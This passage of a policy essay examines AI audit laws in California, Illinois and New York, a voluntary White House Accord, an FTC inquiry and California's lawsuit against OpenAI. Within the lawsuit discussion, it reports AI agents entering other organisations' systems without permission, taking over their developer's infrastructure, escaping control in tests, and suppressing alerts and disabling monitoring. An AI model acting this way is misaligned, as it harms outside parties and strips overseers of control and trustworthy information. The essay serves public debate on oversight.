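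The bill originally gave developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that offered civil immunity for harm caused by a model certified by a state-designated private body. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows a later version under which courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not decide the case.

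Dropping immunity was probably wise. With immunity, developers would have had an incentive to find the most lenient certifier, and people harmed by the model would have borne the losses. Without it, though, developers have only a weak incentive to order an audit. They can show a good result to a jury, but those that expect a bad result can skip the audit.

CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists a companion law on the registration of AI auditors, enacted the same day. California will therefore have a system for approving auditors but won't require anyone to use them. Illinois will require audits by auditors with "demonstrated competence" but will have no approval system of its own. A Californian designation would be one way to demonstrate that competence.

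New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Like California's 2025 law on frontier AI, it does not require a yearly third-party audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These disclosure laws can still help auditors, because a published framework gives them specific claims to check.

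### The White House Accord and federal law

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, oversight by a board committee and an external auditor or evaluator. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It had an effect sooner than the Illinois law will, since OpenAI linked its November pilots to it. But the Accord does not specify access, duration or publication, so OpenAI could decide these for itself in the pilots.

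The Accord would not excuse a developer from the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers follow federal rules instead of its own only if those rules require equivalent incident reporting and independent audits that are at least as strict. This addresses the reasonable complaint that companies should not have to undergo separate audits in 50 states, without letting a weaker federal promise replace a state requirement.

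A federal bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme and require developers to hand over materials such as code, training data and model weights on request. A developer that released an advanced system without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill is close to Stein and colleagues' preference for public testing of critical risks, and very different from the Accord.

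### Official investigations and lawsuits

Even without an audit law, a government can force a company to disclose information. The day after companies signed the Accord, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers.

The FTC enforces federal law against unfair and deceptive business practices. It can demand documents, written answers and testimony, and ask a court to enforce the demand if a company refuses. It can also order companies to explain their practices for a study, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used that power to order seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they tested their companion chatbots for harm to children. But the FTC mostly deals with how businesses treat consumers and competitors, so it has less experience judging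 whether a model could escape its developer's control.

The FTC's powers may also give the Accord a little force. If a company falsely told the public that an independent auditor had checked its controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive.

California is making a similar argument against OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of misleading people about the safety of its development and testing, and of letting its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's testing was a public nuisance because the risk to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighed its value. No court has ruled on these claims.

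The suit covers much more than METR could at OpenAI, where METR's terms restricted it to one incident. It includes alleged access to non-public data from Australian government websites and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which Buck Shlegeris had wanted METR's inquiry to examine. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint also cites over 80 occasions on which agents escaped OpenAI's control in tests. That number comes from OpenAI and does not mean that there were 80 cyberattacks.

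Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in the autumn, but when he sued, his office said the company had still not answered its "detailed questions", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found.

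If the case continues, the state can demand internal records and question employees under oath. An engineer who could not speak freely to METR would have to answer, unless a legal privilege applied. But the state's lawyers are looking for evidence of wrongdoing and OpenAI's lawyers for a defence, so neither side has to give a balanced account, as an auditor does. A court may keep much of the evidence confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees it.

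California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The sum could be much larger if the court instead counted the people whom OpenAI allegedly misled. The state also wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates, which could matter far more than the penalties.

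The case relies partly on what OpenAI chose to publish. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's disclosure that internal agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A prosecutor is entitled to use public statements, but other developers may decide it is safer to publish less. Compulsory reporting would reduce this problem, because less open companies would also have a public record.

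### Objections to compulsory audits

#### The shortage of auditors

Stein and colleagues estimate that a government with the United States' share of the AI industry might need hundreds of auditors, and that examining a single threat could take up to a dozen auditors. There are so few specialists in the world that one government could not hire hundreds without taking most of them from the companies and nonprofits where they work.

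The shortage matters less for a narrow audit. If six developers each needed ten auditors for three months a year, the work would total 180 person-months, or about 15 people working all year. Many of them could be compliance and security specialists from other industries. The shortage is a good reason to limit the deepest tests to the most serious risks, but not to delay checking whether companies follow their own rules. Stein and colleagues also suggest that governments keep a pool of accredited outside experts for periods when many new models arrive at once.

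#### Box-ticking

A 2012 FTC order required Facebook to hire an independent assessor to review its privacy programme every two years. In 2017, the accounting firm PwC judged that Facebook's privacy controls were working effectively. Its review covered a period when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica held data taken from millions of Facebook users, and when Facebook already knew about the problem. An auditor can confirm that a company has the required procedures and still miss the harm those procedures are meant to prevent.

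From 2019, Facebook's assessor could no longer rely mainly on statements from the company's managers, and the FTC gained the power to approve or remove the assessor. Illinois has neither safeguard, but its auditors could avoid relying mainly on managers' statements by testing whether a control works, for instance by planting a harmless false alarm and seeing who responds.

#### Rules that go out of date

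The thresholds in Illinois could exempt companies that should be audited. A well-funded laboratory might train a frontier model, use it only internally and earn almost no revenue. It would escape the audit despite posing many of the risks that motivated the requirement. A developer could also use a large model to train a smaller one that falls below the computing threshold but might still be dangerous.

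Detailed tests written into a statute would quickly become outdated as models learn to recognise them. Illinois avoids this by leaving the details to each company's framework, but this lets companies weaken their own standards if they publish a justification within 30 days. The EU takes a middle course by setting broad duties in the AI Act and putting the details in a code that it can revise more easily. In Illinois, officials must recommend any changes to the law in yearly reports from 2029, but only legislators can make those changes.

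#### Industry influence

The Federal Aviation Administration delegated much of the certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people, and Boeing later admitted that two employees had deceived the agency about the flight-control software involved. Stein and colleagues place aviation among the fields with the most public involvement. Even there, a regulator with wide legal powers can still depend on the company for information.

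California's working groups on standards for AI auditors must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know things that officials do not, and competitors may expose one another's self-serving proposals. But the companies all have an interest in cheap, undemanding audits. Publishing each proposal with its author's employer would help outsiders notice when the final criteria follow the companies' wishes too closely.

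#### Leaks from the state

Secrets are also stolen from governments. In 2016 hackers broke into the system where American companies file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, and traders used the unpublished earnings results to make about $4 million. The theft of model weights or instructions for a biological weapon could do far more damage.

In Illinois, the state receives only the redacted audit, which reduces this danger but makes the redactions harder to check. Officials could instead read the full report at the company's offices, under the same restrictions the Act already allows for auditors. They could then challenge a bad redaction without keeping a copy that a hacker could steal.
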